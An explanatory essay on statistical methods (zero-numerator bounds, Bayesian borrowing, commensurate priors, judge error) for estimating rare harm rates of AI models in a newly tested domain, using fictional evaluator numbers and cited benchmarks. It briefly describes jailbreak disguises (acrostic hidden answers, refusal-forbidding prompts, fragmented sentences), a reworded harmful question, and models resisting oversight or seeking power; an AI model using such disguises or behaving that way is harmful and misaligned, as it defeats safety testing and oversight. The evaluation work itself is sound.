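# Borrowing Evidence Across AI Safety Evaluations to Estimate Rare Harm Rates in a New Domain

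## Estimating a rare harm rate from few tests

Dynamic borrowing is a family of statistical methods for estimating a rate from a few new observations by also using older observations of something similar. The more closely the older results agree with the new ones, the more weight they get. Statisticians developed these methods mainly for clinical trials, where there are few new patients but many records of earlier ones. AI safety testers face a similar shortage when a model gains a new ability, such as operating a computer on its user's behalf. They have few tests of how often the model does harm that way, but may have thousands of test results for older uses such as medical advice. No published AI evaluation appears to have used dynamic borrowing to carry evidence from one kind of harm to another.

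The harm rate is the probability that a model's response to a prompt from a stated population counts as harmful under a stated scoring rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the scoring rule or the sampling method changes the rate even when the model stays the same. The rate also depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to one model and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

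A domain is a category of requests or tasks that evaluators treat as a unit. The new domain is one with few tests, whose harm rate they want to estimate. A source domain is one they have already tested at length. In the fictional example below, an evaluator has five source domains and one new domain. The new domain's 300 prompts produce no harms in one case and three in the other.

| Domain | Prompts | Harms | Observed rate |
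|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Source B | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Source C | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% |
| Source D | 10,000 | 20 | 0.20% |
| Source E | 10,000 | 50 | 0.50% |
| New domain | 300 | 0 or 3 | 0% or 1% |

The evaluator wants to be able to state, with 95% confidence, that the new domain's harm rate is below 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000.

### What 300 clean prompts establish

Suppose none of the 300 prompts produces a harmful response. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be, because a model that does harm once in a thousand responses will usually produce no harm in 300. If the harm rate is p, a single response is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another once the rate is known, then n responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

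The probability of seeing no harm in n = 300 tests is 74% when the true rate is 0.1%, 41% when it is 0.3%, 22% when it is 0.5% and 4.9% when it is 1%. A run with no harm would therefore be unsurprising at a true rate of 0.3% but surprising at 1%. Statisticians call this function the likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown rate.

An upper bound follows once the evaluator decides how much surprise is too much. The usual choice is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

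p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 clean prompts the bound is 0.99%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty. There is a handy approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to np = 3 and the bound to 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, call this the rule of three and trace it to medical statistics of the early 1980s. (Some published bounds use the two-sided form, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 1.2% for the same 300 prompts.)

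The run with no harms therefore falls more than a factor of three short. To bring the upper bound under 0.3% without evidence from other domains, the evaluator needs 998 prompts in the new domain, all without harm. One harm would raise the requirement to about 1,580 prompts.

The other outcome, 3 harms in 300, gives an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 2.6%. That rules out certification, but with so few tests it doesn't quite prove the domain unsafe by the same standard, because a model whose true rate was exactly 0.3% would show three or more harms in 300 prompts about 6% of the time.

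These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but in real test sets they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, a figure Kaur uses as an illustration, 300 prompts provide roughly as much information as 158 independent ones. Treating the fictional evaluator's 300 prompts as independent is therefore a generous assumption.

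### How little a clean result can move belief

An upper bound shows which harm rates remain consistent with the data. To measure how strongly a clean run favors a particular acceptable rate over one that is too high, we use the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the rate is too high, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result does not help distinguish the two rates, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

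Kaur works this out for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests. If 0.1% is the rate that is too high and 0.05% is the acceptable one, a test with no harms has a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, for the higher rate against the lower. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would then give the higher one a 43.5% chance. A single harm in the 520 would have a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and move the same person from even odds to about 61%. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate would take 4,602 prompts with no harms.

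Clean results are much stronger evidence when the rates being compared are higher, and Kaur stresses this as much as the limits. With the same 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, finding no harms shifts the odds about fourteenfold toward the lower rate, which is stronger evidence than one observed harm. The strength of a clean result depends roughly on the number of prompts multiplied by the rate, so finding no harms is informative when several were expected. The fictional evaluator's case falls in between. Comparing 0.3% with 0.15%, 300 prompts with no harms give a likelihood ratio of 0.64.

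Published safety claims often rest on too few tests. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a formal test of whether the capability's rate is below a threshold. Applied to published data, the test shows that several widely cited negative findings used too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The paper also proposes a sequential procedure that checks evidence as it accumulates and can stop early, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. A 40% reduction from 998 prompts would still leave about 600, twice as many as the evaluator has.

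Kaur concludes that, for the rarest harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and base their case on other kinds of evidence. Results from domains already tested are one candidate.

### Putting earlier knowledge into the estimate

Bayesian statistics lets the evaluator express outside evidence as a prior, a distribution that spreads probability over the possible harm rates before any test of the new domain. The evaluator multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the test results and rescales the product so that it adds up to 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution over harm rates given both the outside evidence and the tests.

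For rates, the convenient choice of prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) and its mean is a/(a + b). The likelihood of x harms in n prompts is proportional to p^x(1 − p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two means adding exponents, so the posterior is again a beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) and x harms in n prompts give Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

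This is the beta-binomial update. Winkler and colleagues describe a Beta(a, b) prior as equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b cases. The update adds the number of new harms to a and the number of new harmless responses to b.

An evaluator who claims no prior knowledge of the harm rate might start from a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. If 300 prompts produce no harm, the posterior is Beta(1, 301). Its 95th percentile, the rate below which 95% of the probability lies, is 0.99%, almost the same as the bound derived without a prior. If three of the 300 prompts produce harm, the posterior is Beta(4, 298), with a mean of 1.3% and a 95th percentile of 2.6%.

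Despite that agreement, the choice of a flat prior affects the bound. Another standard prior meant to express ignorance, Beta(0.5, 0.5), lowers the bound after 300 clean prompts to 0.64% with no additional evidence. Winkler and colleagues show that the choice among such priors makes little difference in many applications but a large one when no events have been observed. They add that a flat prior is a strange description of anyone's beliefs about a rare event, since it puts half its probability on rates above 50%. Nobody who tests a commercial AI model for rare harms believes beforehand that a rate that high is as likely as not.

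They argue for using existing knowledge, and their example resembles the evaluator's problem. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent before a scan, and an established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients given a new agent has had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts its risk below 1.8%. Suppose a doctor expects the new agent to resemble the old one and is 95% sure, before seeing these results, that its risk is under 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments and lowers the upper bound after the 167 clean cases to 0.11%.

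Under the counting rule, that prior is equivalent to only 28 patients, yet it cuts the bound sixteenfold. This is because its *a* is near zero, which puts most of the prior probability on rates close to zero, and a run with no harmful outcomes does not shift that probability towards higher rates. The apparent size of a prior can therefore be a poor guide to its influence, and anyone reading a low bound should check *a* as well as *a* + *b*.

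In the evaluator's case, a Beta(1, 698) prior would be just enough. Combined with 300 harm-free prompts, it gives Beta(1, 998), whose 95th percentile is just under 0.3%. The evaluator therefore needs evidence equivalent to roughly 700 earlier prompts with one harm among them. The source domains have 50,000 prompts, but the evaluator still has to determine how many of them can count as prompts from the new domain.

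### No pooling and complete pooling

The most cautious approach is no pooling, which means estimating each domain's harm rate using only that domain's results. If no harm appears in the new domain's tests, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.99%.

Complete pooling treats all six domains as a single population with one harm rate. After a run with no harms in the new domain, the total is 87 harms in 50,300 prompts. That is a rate of 0.17%, with an upper bound near 0.21%, which is low enough for the evaluator to certify the new domain comfortably.

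In the table of results, source E had 50 harms in 10,000 prompts, and even a cautious lower bound on its rate, 0.39%, is above the threshold. One of the five tested domains would therefore fail. A calculation that assumes all domains share a rate of 0.17% assumes that the new domain would pass, which is what the evaluator is supposed to check. A new domain with E's observed rate of 0.5% would still have a 22% chance of producing no harms in 300 prompts.

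Complete pooling also responds little to harms observed in the new domain, because the source tests outnumber the new ones by more than 160 to 1. With 3 harms in the new domain, the pooled bound stays at 0.21%, and the evaluator would certify a domain with an observed rate of 1%. The bound would remain under 0.3% even if as many as 43 of the 300 new prompts, or 14%, produced harms.

### How clinical trials came to borrow

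Medical statisticians met the same dilemma decades earlier. A standard trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a control, often a placebo or the usual care. The control has frequently been through several earlier trials, so each new trial spends part of its effort remeasuring something doctors roughly know. Using the old control patients can make a trial smaller or its estimates more precise. Without them, an adequate trial is sometimes impossible because the disease is too rare or because the patients are children, who are hard to recruit, as Chen, Braga Santos and colleagues note in *From priors to performance* (2026). The statistician Stuart Pocock popularised combining old and new control patients in a 1976 paper, according to Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (2020). He set strict conditions, including that the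 earlier study should have had the same investigators, similar patients and roughly the same period. Care improves and definitions shift, so old controls can mislead even when the treatment has the same name. Borrowing has since gained enough acceptance that the US Food and Drug Administration discusses it in draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026).

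Borrowing earlier data can make an estimate more or less accurate, depending on how close the old and new rates are. Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014), in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, considered a planned trial with 200 control patients and an earlier study in which 65 of 100 control patients responded. Pooling the two made the estimate of the control group's response rate more accurate, on average, if the true rate in the new trial was between 58% and 73%. Outside that range, the bias from the old data outweighed the benefit of the larger sample.

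AI evaluators would stretch the method further than Pocock did. He wanted to combine patients on the same treatment, whereas medical advice and computer use are different activities that involve the same model. The closer medical analogue is the basket trial, which tests one drug against several diseases at once. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) found 37 mid-stage trials that borrowed information. Fourteen shared it between groups within the same trial, and most of those were basket trials.

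### Partial pooling

Pocock's paper also included a way to borrow only part of the old data. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022) describes how he allowed for a bias between the old and new control groups, treating it as a random quantity with an average of zero and a spread that the statistician fixes in advance. A spread of zero means the groups are identical, which is complete pooling. As the spread grows, the old patients count for less, until only the new ones count. Everything between these two extremes is partial pooling.

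A cruder version is enough to show how partial pooling changes the evaluator's numbers. It starts from the flat Beta(1, 1) prior and adds the 50,000 source prompts and their 87 harms, but counts each source prompt as only a fraction of a new one. At a weight of one hundredth, for example, the sources contribute the equivalent of 500 prompts with 0.87 harms.

| Weight of a source prompt | Prior for the new domain | Upper bound after 0 of 300 | Upper bound after 3 of 300 |
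|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.99% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | Beta(1.87, 500.13) | 0.56% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | Beta(9.7, 4,992.3) | 0.29% | 0.36% |
| 1 (complete pooling) | Beta(88, 49,914) | 0.21% | 0.21% |

After a run with no observed harms, the new domain passes at a weight of one tenth and fails at one hundredth. Both rows use the same tests, so whether the domain passes depends on the weight the evaluator chose.

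A fixed weight has two further defects. First, it stays the same however much the new results disagree with the sources. At a weight of one tenth, three harms in 300 tests still give a bound of 0.36%, far below the observed 1%, even though three harms would have only about a 1.6% chance of occurring if the new domain shared the sources' average rate. Dynamic borrowing fixes this by lowering the weight as the disagreement grows. Second, pooling the 87 harms keeps the sources' average rate but discards the spread of their rates, from 0.02% to 0.5%, which is the best available evidence of how far a sixth domain's rate might be from the other five. A sensible weight therefore depends on how much harm rates vary between domains, and the evaluator needs measurements of actual models to estimate that.

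## How alike harm rates are across domains, and what the counts measure

Borrowing helps only if a model's harm rates in tested domains are a fair guide to its rate in an untested one. There is a decent argument that they should be, because the same network answers every request and developers usually train it to decline many kinds of harmful request at once. Refusal also seems to depend largely on one mechanism. Following earlier research, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a single direction associated with refusing in the internal activity of each of five openly available models. Shifting the activity away from that direction made harmful answers more likely on a test set whose questions range from phishing emails to spreading xenophobia. If one mechanism produces every refusal, a model in which it is strong should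 have low harm rates in every domain.

A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognizes the harm, and it may learn to do so one domain at a time. Developers also strengthen refusals in single domains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, after OpenAI applied new training techniques, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures on those tests fell almost fivefold, but failures in other domains, such as medical advice, may not have fallen as much.

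Giving a model new tools can put it in situations far from those in its safety training. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. On average the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, and the safest model did so in 6.3%. Extra training on medicine did not reliably lower the violation rate. Only seven of the 14 medically specialized models had a lower rate than their general-purpose counterparts.

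Longer tasks have higher harm rates because they give the model more chances to cause harm. If each action has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, a task of 50 independent actions has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one harmful action. A model could be as careful at each step of a computer task as it is in a single answer and still have a harm rate about 50 times higher, because the evaluator counts tasks in one domain and answers in the other.

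Training can push two harm rates in opposite directions. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models to regard themselves as subordinate to human authority. These models were the least prone to behavior such as seeking power or resisting oversight, but the most willing to help with ordinary harms such as misinformation and illegal acts.

### What category results show

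Harm categories look much alike in a Chinese safety benchmark from September 2026. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote two queries for each of 269 points in a safety policy, 538 in all. They then created another 8,877 queries by disguising these in 21 ways, such as cutting a sentence into fragments for the model to reassemble. Four large models answered every query once. Across the seven harm categories, the models' average unsafe rate on the disguised queries ranged from 18.3% for illegal activities to 23.6% for a catch-all category.

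It is hard to tell whether that five-point spread is real. The paper doesn't give the number of queries per category, but equal shares would mean about 5,000 scored responses in each. If those were independent, the standard error of a category's rate would be about 0.6 points, and the seven categories would clearly differ. But each policy point produced 33 disguised queries, and four models answered each query, so 132 responses share each policy point. If responses that share a policy point have a correlation of 0.1, the correction for related prompts reduces 5,000 responses to the equivalent of about 355 independent ones, and the standard error grows to more than two points. Seven categories with the same true rate would then typically spread over nearly six points, so the observed differences may be only noise.

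Averaging over four models also hides some of the variation that matters to an evaluator who has to certify a single model. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe responses to 32.1% of the disguised queries about sexual content, compared with 24.9% of all disguised queries.

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) found much larger differences. The researchers started with a small model that complied with over 90% of harmful requests, and trained versions of it on 500 examples of safe responses and 500 of ordinary helpfulness. Some versions got safety examples from many categories, some only from harassment and some only from illegal acts. The researchers removed anything chemical or biological from the harassment examples, and misinformation from the illegal-acts examples, so that one category was missing from each narrowly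 trained version's safety training. They ran the experiment four times, each time with safe responses written from a different ethical outlook.

The table gives the harm rates for the virtue-ethics outlook on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with five responses to each.

| Category | Prompts | Before safety training | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
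|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 97.6% | 8.6% | 44.3% | 8.1% |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 89.2% | 5.8% | 37.3% | 13.8% |
| Harassment | 21 | 85.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| General harm | 18 | 95.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Illegal acts | 53 | 93.2% | 2.6% | 17.4% | 7.2% |
| Misinformation | 54 | 90.7% | 4.1% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Training in one category clearly carried over to others. Across the four outlooks, harassment-only training cut the harm rate on chemical and biological requests from 97.6% to between 31.9% and 44.3%. Training on illegal acts cut the rate for misinformation from 90.7% to between 13.3% and 28.9%. Yet in all eight narrowly trained models, the harm rate was higher in the held-out category than in the trained one. The widest gap, 1.0% against 44.3%, is far too large to be due to chance. Even if five responses to a prompt were only as informative as one,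 the standard error of that difference would be about 8 points.

The smaller gaps are less certain. After broad training, the rates in the table range from 1.0% to 8.6%. Chance would not normally produce that much variation in 1,200 independent responses, but it easily could if responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Del Pinal and colleagues treat the five responses to each prompt as independent in their significance tests between models, although their confidence intervals resample whole prompts. The large drops from the untrained model are too big to be explained by chance under either assumption.

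A new domain is usually like the held-out category, because developers had little safety data for it when they trained the model. Newness alone is therefore a reason to expect a higher harm rate. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because commercial developers train much larger models on far broader safety data.

Developers of commercial models report safety results by category in system cards, but these figures are poor evidence of how alike harm rates are across domains. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI says it built the category tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A gap between two categories therefore partly reflects how hard each category's test cases are, and even a gap too large for chance would not establish that the domains differ in ordinary use. Matching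 low rates would not show that the domains are alike, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Successive versions of a model offer a hint about whether results in different categories change together. Anthropic described the safety results of its Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5, but found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on tests of Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity.

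### From high rates to rates below 1%

The fictional evaluator's threshold is 0.3%, and almost all of these results are far above it. The undisguised Chinese queries come closest, with unsafe rates of 0.93%, 1.12%, 1.86% and 3.35% for the four models (5, 6, 10 and 18 unsafe responses). These 39 unsafe responses, spread over seven categories, are too few to show whether the categories differ.

The same benchmark gives some reason to doubt that high rates predict low ones. Kimi-K2.5 had a lower unsafe rate than DeepSeek-V3.2 on plain queries but a higher one on disguised queries. Disguising the queries multiplied DeepSeek's rate by about 7 and Kimi's by about 16. The plain rates are based on only 10 and 18 unsafe responses, so part of that difference may be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a fixed conversion factor between plain and disguised rates.

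In the Chinese benchmark, the odds of an unsafe response in the worst category were about 1.4 times those in the best. If that ratio held for rare harms, category rates might run from 0.10% to 0.14%, and borrowing among them would be safe. The rates in the fictional source domains run from 0.02% to 0.5%, a factor of 25. Neither the Chinese benchmark nor the held-out experiment can show which spread is more realistic for rare harms, because a category of 50 prompts will usually produce no harmful responses when the true rate is 0.1%.

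### Judge error

A count of harms is only as good as the decisions about which responses are harmful. With thousands of responses, evaluators usually leave those decisions to another AI model, called a judge. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Its false positive rate is therefore 1 minus its specificity. If the true harm rate is p, the share of responses that the judge flags is

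q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Suppose a judge catches every harmful response but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. A domain with a true harm rate of 0.01% then appears to have a rate of 0.51%, and a domain with a true rate of 0.1% appears to have a rate of 0.60%, so a tenfold difference in true rates looks like a difference of less than 20%.

In the fictional evaluator's table, the same judge would add about 50 false flags to each source domain. Sources A to E would show 52, 55, 60, 70 and 100 harms instead of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The worst domain would look about twice as bad as the best, when it is actually 25 times as bad. A method that borrows more when rates agree would then borrow heavily because of the judge's mistakes.

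If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, solving the equation for p recovers the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula for imperfect screening tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For a flagged share of 0.51%, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, it correctly gives 0.01%.

When harm rates are low, a small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the corrected estimate, because the correction subtracts one small number from another that is almost the same. If the false positive rate is 0.4%, the same 0.51% flag rate implies a true harm rate of 0.11%, eleven times as high. If it is 0.6%, the formula gives a negative harm rate. People would have to check about 19,000 harmless responses by hand to estimate the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points. That margin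 is still as large as the higher of the two harm rates the evaluator is trying to tell apart.

Even if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, false flags would still add random noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.01% and 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 108,000 prompts in each domain, compared with roughly 11,000 if the judge made no errors.

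Actual judges can be much worse than the one in this example. Yang and colleagues tested seven automated judges on responses to the disguised queries. False positive rates ranged from 3.1% to 68.9%, and sensitivity ranged from 23.1% to 63.5%. Disguised queries are hard to judge, and the reference labels came largely from other AI models, with three experts checking samples, so these figures also contain errors. The judges' error rates also varied with the material, which matters more for borrowing. When the target model had to write lines whose first letters spelled out a harmful phrase, the seven judges caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe responses. Error rates measured in a source domain may therefore be badly wrong for a new domain, which has few checked responses for measuring them again.

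Domains with the same true rate can also have different measured rates for this reason. If the true rate is 0.1% in two domains, and a judge catches every harmful case but has a false positive rate of 0.2% in one domain and 0.8% in the other, the measured rates would be about 0.3% and 0.9%.

When a judge flags only 50 or 60 responses in 10,000, people can check every flag and remove the false positives. This doesn't catch the harmful responses that the judge passed, which are the only concern when a run produces no flags. With a sensitivity of 63.5%, the highest of the seven judges, 300 prompts without a flag give an upper bound of 1.56% on the harm rate, compared with 0.99% for a perfect judge.

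### Repeated and related prompts

Because a model's answers vary, evaluators often send the same prompt many times. The correction for related prompts also covers these repeats. It involves dividing by a number called the design effect, which is simple to calculate.

Take k prompts with m responses each, and score a response as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, and assume that responses to different prompts are uncorrelated. The variance of the total for one prompt is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

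m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the responses were independent, the variance would be m p(1 − p), so the design effect, in square brackets, is the factor by which repetition increases the variance.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts 100 times each and the intraclass correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 198 independent tests. Sending each prompt 10 times would give about 182. More repeats can never raise the total above 200, which is the number of prompts divided by the intraclass correlation (k/ρ).

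The correlation ρ depends on how unevenly harm is distributed over prompts, and equals the variance of the prompts' individual harm probabilities divided by p(1 − p). Suppose a domain has an average harm rate p of 0.1%. If every prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing harm, ρ is zero and repeating a prompt is as informative as trying a new one. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces harm and the others never do, ρ is 1 and repeats add no information. If one prompt in 100 has a 10% chance and the others have none, ρ is about 0.1. If a run produces no harms, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from it and has to assume a value or take one from the source domains.

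Different prompts can overlap almost as much as repeats. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts with similar meanings and assumed that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. On four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool, they found that counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. HarmBench, the source of the 240 requests in the held-out experiment, was also clustered, but less than the Garak sets. If the same factors applied to the fictional evaluator's 300 clean prompts, the upper bound would be between 1.3% and 5.4%.

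Ignoring overlap among prompts makes differences look more certain than they are. On a Garak test involving terminal control codes, the raw success rate was 31% for one small model and 21% for another. After Llewellyn and colleagues gave each group of similar prompts equal weight, the estimates were 26% and 24%. An evaluator who relied on the raw gap would discard data that agree quite well. When a judge has the same false positive rate across domains, its errors make different domains look similar.

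### Wording and elicitation

The way testers ask can matter more than what they ask about. In the Chinese benchmark, average unsafe rates differed by five points between categories of harm. Between the 21 kinds of disguise they ran from about 6%, for prompts that forbid the model to refuse, to 91%, for prompts that hide a short harmful answer in the first letters of a text. (Nine of the disguises used only half of the original queries, so the comparison is rough.)

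Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a harmful question, even without disguising it as an attacker would, often shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. They used importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately less safe copy of the tested model and reweights them.

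When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. When the question was reworded as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", the estimate was 19%. This was the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so the typical shift was smaller. But a harm rate is an average, so a single bad wording can dominate it. Even if the other 24 rewordings had no chance of producing harm, the average over the 25 would be 0.76%, roughly 8,000 times the estimate for the original question. A tester who used only the original question would call the model safe on this topic, even though its average over the 25 rewordings is well above a 0.3% threshold.

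Taking one answer per prompt can hide differences just as much. When Angell and colleagues took the one answer each model produces with randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the harmful questions. After 10,000 random samples per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. Two domains could likewise have the same harm rate on single answers but differ when people ask the same questions thousands of times a day.

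Harm counts are comparable across domains only if testers tried about equally hard in each. Suppose they have spent years attacking a model's medical advice with disguised requests but have so far sent its computer-use mode only plain ones. A lower count for computer use would then reflect the weaker testing as well as the model's behavior. The between-domain standard deviation is meant to measure how much true harm rates differ among domains, but if the evaluator estimated it from raw counts, the estimate would also include differences in testing.

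Prediction can still work when results are sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to reliably predict how likely the other 70% were to include a question above a given level of risk. But both parts contained rewordings of the same questions by the same paraphrasing model, whereas prompts in a new domain concern different tasks and often come from different testers.

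## Commensurate priors: tying a new domain to one already tested

An evaluator can't know beforehand how closely a new domain's harm rate will match the rate in a domain already tested. A commensurate prior treats that closeness as an unknown to estimate. *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information* (Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method for clinical trials. *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials* (Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin, 2012) extended it to a wider range of regression models.

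Commensurate priors were developed for trials with only one or a few earlier studies to borrow from. Hobbs (2012) explains in the slides *Bayesian Clinical Trial Methodologies* that the usual way of combining studies, which estimates how much they differ, is not meant for fewer than four studies. Analysts with fewer therefore assumed that old and new patients were alike, and risked a badly biased answer. An evaluator with one well-tested domain and one new domain has the same problem.

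### Two rates and a link between them

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the rate of harm. When harms are rare, the odds almost equal the rate, so a difference in log-odds corresponds to a ratio of rates. A difference of 0.69 means one rate is about twice the other, and a difference of 2.3 means it is about ten times the other.

The source domain has true log-odds θ₀, which the evaluator estimates from the source tests. The new domain has its own true log-odds, θ. The commensurate prior links them by assuming that θ is normally distributed around θ₀:

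θ ~ Normal(θ₀, 1/τ).

Here τ is the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. A large τ ties the two rates closely together, and a small τ lets them differ more. The evaluator also gives τ a prior, then uses the test results to update θ₀, θ and τ together. If the new results disagree with the source, small values of τ become more probable and the source loses influence, which makes the borrowing dynamic.

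### How much weight the source gets

We first hold τ fixed. Let y be the observed log-odds in the new domain and y₀ the observed log-odds in the source, and suppose both have roughly normal sampling errors, with variances s² and s₀². For x harms in n prompts, the variance is about 1/x + 1/(n − x), which is close to 1/x when harms are rare.

Before any new tests, the evaluator's best guess at θ is y₀. That guess can be wrong because the source tests measured θ₀ with error, which contributes s₀², and because the new domain may differ from the source, which contributes 1/τ. The prior for θ is therefore normal with mean y₀ and variance s₀² + 1/τ. The new tests supply a second estimate, y, with variance s². The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by 1 over its variance, which gives

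estimate = w × y₀ + (1 − w) × y, with w = s² / (s² + s₀² + 1/τ).

Suppose the fictional evaluator borrows only from source C, with 10 harms in 10,000 prompts, and finds 3 harms in the new domain's 300. Then y₀ is −6.91 with a variance of 0.100, and y is −4.60 with a variance of 0.337. If τ is 200, the weight on the source is 0.337/(0.337 + 0.100 + 0.005), or 0.76. The combined log-odds are −6.36, a harm rate of about 0.17%. If τ is 1, the weight falls to 0.23 and the same test results give an estimate of about 0.58%, more than three times as high.

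The formula also shows that τ limits how much a source can contribute. More source tests shrink s₀² towards zero but leave 1/τ unchanged. Because x harms give a variance of about 1/x, a source with τ = 5 can never provide much more evidence than five harms would, however many prompts the evaluator runs in it.

### When the new domain shows no harms

With no harms in 300 prompts, the normal approximation fails because the observed odds are zero, which has no logarithm, and the variance formula divides by zero.

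A common fix for a zero count is to add half a harmful response and half a harmless one. For 0 of 300, that gives a rate of about 0.17%, which is higher than source C's 0.10%. With τ = 1, the combined estimate is 0.12%, so seeing 300 harmless responses would have raised the evaluator's estimate above the source rate.

The remedy is to keep the commensurate prior but replace the normal approximation for the test results with the exact binomial likelihood, which is (1 − p)³⁰⁰ after a clean run. No simple formula gives the posterior, so it has to be computed numerically. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021) set up the commensurate prior for trials this way, with binomial counts and log-odds, in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*.

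The table gives the exact results for source C, assuming a flat prior on the source's log-odds. The bounds are 95th percentiles, as before.

| τ | 95% range for the new rate if the source's is 0.1% | Upper bound after 0 of 300 | Upper bound after 3 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.087% to 0.115% | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 0.04% to 0.24% | 0.21% | 0.44% |
| 1 | 0.014% to 0.71% | 0.29% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0002% to 33% | 0.30% | 2.0% |

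The approximation is less accurate with as few as three harms. At τ = 200, the exact calculation gives an average of 0.13% for the new domain's harm rate, while the formula gives 0.17%.

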